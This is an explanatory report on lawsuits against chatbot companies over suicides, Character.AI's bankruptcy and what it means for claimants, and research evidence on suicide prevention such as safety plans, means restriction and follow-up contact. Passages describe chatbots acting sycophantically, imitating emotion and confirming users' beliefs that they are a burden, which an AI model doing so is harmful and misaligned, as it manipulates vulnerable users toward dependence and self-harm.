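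Companies have also tried to keep cases out of court or delay them, with mixed results. Character.AI's terms required private arbitration of disputes, but Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025) reports that in one Texas case an arbitrator found a minor's claims fell outside that clause, and a judge let them continue. OpenAI asked a federal court to pause or dismiss a suit over a murder-suicide because a similar case was already before a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His ruling allowed both cases to go ahead but did not decide whether the claims were sound.

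States can sue on grounds that mostly avoid the problem of causation. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The suits also present sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways of manipulating users and making them dependent.

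To win on the main accusation, a state must prove that OpenAI misled consumers, but not why any particular person died. That makes these suits easier to win than the families' cases, but also narrower. The claim would be much weaker against a company that released the same chatbot without making promises about safety. A state's victory also wouldn't automatically compensate anyone, as Social Media Victims Law Center's *ChatGPT Lawsuits for Suicide & Self Harm* (2026) points out about Florida's suit.

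Kentucky is suing Character.AI and its founders under consumer protection and data protection laws. Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that the state is asking the court to bar the company from further deceptive or unfair practices.

### What Character.AI's bankruptcy means for claimants

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. It cited possible liabilities from lawsuits, but it was also losing money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), drawing on 404 Media's reporting, puts its 2025 computing costs at $10 million a month and its revenue from all sources at never more than $5.3 million a month.

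The filing triggered an *automatic stay*, which stops most lawsuits against the bankrupt company. Levine (2026) reported in June, in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, that more families were still suing. Those families, and any who find a child's conversations later, must now file their claims against the company in the bankruptcy case by the court's deadline. A bankruptcy judge can't decide the value of a wrongful death claim for the purpose of paying it, so a disputed claim may still go to trial in another court.

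Winning such a claim may bring little money. Secured creditors and bankruptcy costs come first, and most injury claims share what is left with the company's ordinary debts. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. A newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform in an auction that ended in early December, with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence and some other assets. The two sales would raise at most about $45 million in cash. If the money left after priority payments covered 20% of the remaining debts, a family with a $5 million claim would get $1 million. Insurance could add to that.

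Families can't simply sue the new owner instead. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks for a sale "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows. Old claims would then attach to the money from the sale, not the platform. Someone the chatbot harms after the sale could still sue the buyer. People harmed earlier who have not yet discovered it are in the hardest position, though courts sometimes refuse to bind claimants who had no fair chance to take part in the case.

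Google and Character.AI's founders are not bankrupt, so plaintiffs may now be able to recover more from them than from the company. The stay normally protects only the company that filed for bankruptcy, though other defendants sometimes ask a court to extend it to them. The same issue has come up in the Camp Mystic bankruptcy, where families asked for confirmation that they could continue to sue the camp's individual owners, according to The Texas Lawbook. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that Google or the founders were themselves responsible, and Google denies any role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology.

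The bankruptcy may also affect the families who settled in January. If Character.AI still owed them money in October, they are now creditors for that amount. The settlement terms are confidential, and the court documents Bot Mutiny reviewed do not explain how the bankruptcy will treat the lawsuits.

States are in a better position than families because the automatic stay has an exception for governments enforcing the law. Kentucky can probably keep seeking an order against the company's practices, but it would have to wait with the other creditors to collect any money. An order against the old company might have little effect once someone else runs the platform.

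Forty-two attorneys general have moved to block Character.ai's bankruptcy sale over the privacy of children's chats. They estimate that 2.1 million of the platform's American accounts belong to minors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). The company promises in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to Smirks and Pangs. The court is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026.

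Keeping those chats from a buyer protects children's privacy, but deleting them could destroy the best evidence a family has. Parents often learn about the conversations months after a death, and without a log they could not show what the chatbot wrote. The court could protect both interests by having the old company or an independent custodian seal the records and release a child's conversations only to that child or their family.

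## What protects a person when awareness is not enough

People can prepare in advance so that they depend less on resisting a harmful message in the moment. Someone who gives a friend their car keys before a party doesn't have to judge at midnight whether they are fit to drive. This kind of preparation suits a suicidal crisis, when a person may be unable to think carefully enough to correct for a message's influence. Most of the evidence for it predates chatbots, and no trial has tested it against a chatbot's messages.

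### A plan written in advance

A *safety plan* is a short list that a person at risk writes with a clinician, in their own words. It usually covers the warning signs of a crisis, things to do alone, people and places that can distract them, people to ask for help, professionals to contact, and ways to keep things they could use to harm themselves out of reach.

Safety plans have largely replaced the *no-suicide contract*, in which a patient promised not to act on suicidal thoughts. *Safety Planning* reports that there is no evidence such contracts work, and that patients may hide suicidal thoughts for fear of disappointing the clinician. A safety plan gives patients steps to take when these thoughts occur, rather than relying on a promise to resist them.

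In 2018, Barbara Stanley, Gregory Brown and colleagues reported on 1,640 patients at emergency departments for US veterans. Over six months, 3.0% of those who received a safety plan and follow-up calls engaged in suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care, or one fewer person for every 44 patients. But the researchers compared different hospitals instead of assigning patients at random, so differences between the hospitals or their patients may explain some of the gap. Brown University (2017) describes another non-randomised trial, of a similar programme for nearly 1,400 emergency patients, in which the risk of a new attempt fell by 20% and the total number of attempts by 30%.

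*Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a pooled estimate that safety planning reduces adults' risk of suicidal behaviour by 43% (95% confidence interval 20% to 59%). House (2022), in *Safety planning-type interventions for suicide prevention*, objected that some of the pooled studies didn't define suicidal behaviour clearly, and that only one explained how it counted self-harm with unclear intent. He concluded that we mainly need better studies of safety planning, which he called "tempting to support on grounds of common sense".

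A later study of this kind, *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention* (Weinstock, Jones and colleagues, 2025), randomised 800 people in two US jails who had recently attempted suicide or intended to. Half were offered a safety plan and follow-up calls. Among the 655 people who were released, those offered the plan and calls averaged 1.82 suicide events each over the next year (attempts, preparations, related hospital stays and deaths), 42% fewer than the 3.11 in the other group.

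About the same share of people had no events with the plan (45.3%) as without it (46.6%). The groups differed most in the share who had ten or more events, which was 3.5% with the plan and 8.6% without it. The plan therefore seems to have made repeated crises less frequent without preventing the first one. It did not significantly reduce suicidal thoughts. This fits theories that treat thinking about suicide and attempting it as separate processes, and it suggests that a plan can help someone who still believes a harmful message. Only three people are known to have died by suicide, too few to show any effect on deaths.

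The evidence that safety plans help teenagers is much weaker. *Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) pooled five studies and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital. The studies were small, so they don't rule out a benefit. *Longitudinal trajectories of non-suicidal self-injury, suicidal ideation, and suicide attempts* linked parents' views of the plan to reductions in their children's self-injury but not in suicidal thoughts, which may mean that involving parents matters.

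### Keeping dangerous means out of reach

Keeping dangerous means at a distance can protect people whatever they believe. Suicidal crises are usually short, so if an obstacle delays access until morning, most will have passed by then. Whiteside told Frances that reducing access to a person's preferred method is one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide.

The evidence for limiting access to means of suicide comes mainly from whole populations. In several countries, suicides fell after a commonly used means became less dangerous or harder to obtain, and most people did not switch to another. Researchers can't randomise a country, and other things change at the same time, but these studies are large enough to measure effects on deaths, and most trials are not. There is less direct evidence about what happens when one family locks something dangerous away.

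Delay alone doesn't always help. Many consumer laws give buyers a few days to cancel a purchase, but the legal scholar Jeff Sovern found in 2014 that only about 1% do. Those buyers have to act to undo a decision, whereas someone whose access to dangerous means has been restricted has to act to carry one out. Exhaustion and second thoughts therefore both help keep that person safe.

### Staying in touch after a crisis

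In the 1970s, the Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent former patients who had dropped out of care short letters that said the hospital hoped they were well and asked for nothing. National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* reports that, in a randomised study, people who received the letters were less likely to die by suicide than those who did not. The recipients knew who had sent the letters and could easily guess why. Understanding the purpose of an emotional message apparently does not stop it from helping someone, or from hurting them if it is cruel.

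Some programmes follow up after a suicide attempt with calls, postcards or a few sessions of therapy. Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt*, pooled 23 randomised trials and found that these programmes reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%. If 15 in 100 people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 11 would with the programme. When the researchers adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished, the estimate rose to 13 in 100 and was consistent with no benefit. Suicidal thoughts also fell slightly, but this effect faded over time.

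Roncete, Farhat and colleagues (2026), in *Acute‐Phase Interventions After Self‐Harm for Preventing Suicide and Recurrence*, found no significant reduction in repeat self-harm in trials that began within a month of an episode. They counted self-harm with or without intent to die, which may explain their less favourable result. In seven trials with more than a year of follow-up, brief contact reduced the odds of death by suicide by 66% (95% confidence interval 21% to 85%). Deaths are rare, so a few more or fewer could change this estimate, and they calculate that brief contact might have no benefit in a new setting.

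Nobody knows whether people benefit most from the advice, the practical support or the feeling that someone remembers them. Only one of the 36 trials that Homan and colleagues reviewed used digital technology, so these results don't show that chatbot messages would have the same effect.

### What a second person adds

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time. Some told Asch that they had done so while believing the group was wrong, so awareness had not been enough for them either. When one actor disagreed, participants went along with the majority 5% to 10% of the time, and even a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity.

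The size of this effect probably doesn't carry over to chatbots. Asch's participants faced a unanimous group and could check the answer by looking. A chatbot user faces only one source, can't see at a glance whether they are a burden, and may have believed they were long before the chatbot agreed. Asch also measured what people said in front of strangers, not what they believed. One clear disagreement could still plausibly make it easier to doubt a belief that nobody has yet contradicted. A second chatbot would be a poor source of that disagreement, because it may have been trained into the same tendency to agree.

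Another person also brings information from outside the conversation, which Dana's 15 messages about her colleague lacked. And a person can do things a chatbot can't, such as stay the night, lock something away or come along to a clinic.

There is little research on how much friends and relatives can help. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* describes a Canadian study by Mishara and colleagues of 131 people who were each worried about a suicidal man. Each person took part in one of four support programmes, and afterwards the men reportedly had fewer suicidal thoughts and made fewer attempts. The four programmes worked equally well, but the study had no group without support, so the men might have improved anyway.

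### Asking directly about suicide

The evidence does not support the fear that asking about suicide plants the idea, though this fear may keep friends and parents from raising the subject. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, found no study in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked with people who were not, and found no significant effect on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. They still want more high-quality trials before ruling out harm.

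*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) found that suicidal thoughts fell slightly after participants were asked about suicide, by 0.13 standard deviations, and fell more in adolescents. This compares the same people before and after, and some may already have been improving.

Individual reactions can differ from the average. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some people at high risk said that repeated questions on a phone had intensified their suicidal thoughts for a few hours, though none reported that this affected their behaviour. Being questioned repeatedly by phone is quite different from having a parent ask once and stay to listen. Applying findings from studies and clinics to a conversation at home is an inference, but a reasonable one.

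### Training people to recognise manipulation

*Inoculation* teaches people about manipulative techniques before they encounter them, usually by showing weakened examples and explaining how the techniques work. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,025 people found that inoculation games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

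Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) made short videos about several manipulation techniques, including emotionally manipulative language, and ran some of them as adverts on YouTube. Viewers who answered a question within a day were about 5% better at recognising a technique. The benefits of this kind of training, called inoculation, start to fade after about two weeks. Texts and videos seem to work for roughly a month and games for less, although reminders can extend the effect.

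None of these trials shows that inoculation would protect anyone in a suicidal crisis. They measured how people in a calm state judged headlines and posts about public matters, not how anyone felt after a trusted companion told them that nobody would miss them. Training improves recognition, but recognising the FBI's letter did not stop it from hurting King. A crisis may also come many months after the training. Inoculation could still help earlier, if it leads someone to end a conversation or tell a friend about it before they are in danger.

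### What users, families and clinicians can do

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Write a safety plan with a clinician who then follows up | Tested in adults, with fewer suicide events; no clear benefit yet in adolescents |
| Ask directly about suicide | Tested in studies and clinics, with no sign of harm on average |
| Keep dangerous means out of reach | Population studies; little direct evidence for single households |
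| Stay in touch after a crisis | Tested for health services; an inference for friends and family |
| Leave the conversation and contact a person | Inference |
| Ask about chatbot use without blame | Inference |
| Keep the record | Inference |

A user who notices that a conversation is making death seem more reasonable should stop replying and contact a friend, a relative, a therapist or a crisis line such as 988. They don't have to work out first whether the chatbot is manipulating them. Leaving the conversation stops further messages but could also leave the person alone, so it is best to contact someone at the same time. To get through the worst moments, Whiteside suggests stopping anything that adds to the danger, including alcohol and drugs, calming the body with slow breathing or cold water, and then reconnecting with someone. Reading stories of recovery may also help. In an Austrian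 trial of 266 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, reading one had a small benefit that was still present a week later.

A friend or parent can ask what the person talks to the chatbot about, and whether it has ever discussed dying. Blame is likely to end that conversation, and shame kept Sophie Rottenberg from confiding in the people around her. If a parent takes a companion chatbot away without warning, the loss may feel like a bereavement, as it may have for Sewell Setzer, so the parent should plan to be around afterwards. If the person may harm themselves soon, someone should stay with them and call a crisis line or emergency services.

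Clinicians can ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about sleep or alcohol. They can also ask whether the patient, like Rottenberg, has told a chatbot anything they haven't told a person. If late-night chatbot conversations tend to come before a crisis, the patient can list them as a warning sign in the safety plan, next to the name of someone to call instead. That person could also be the trusted contact on the patient's chatbot account.

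Anyone worried about a conversation should save it before deleting the app or account. The full record can show a clinician which beliefs the chatbot kept confirming and at what hours, and it may later matter to a regulator or court. An adult's chats are private, so relatives should normally ask before reading them. The user doesn't need to reread the messages alone, since they may hurt as much the second time.
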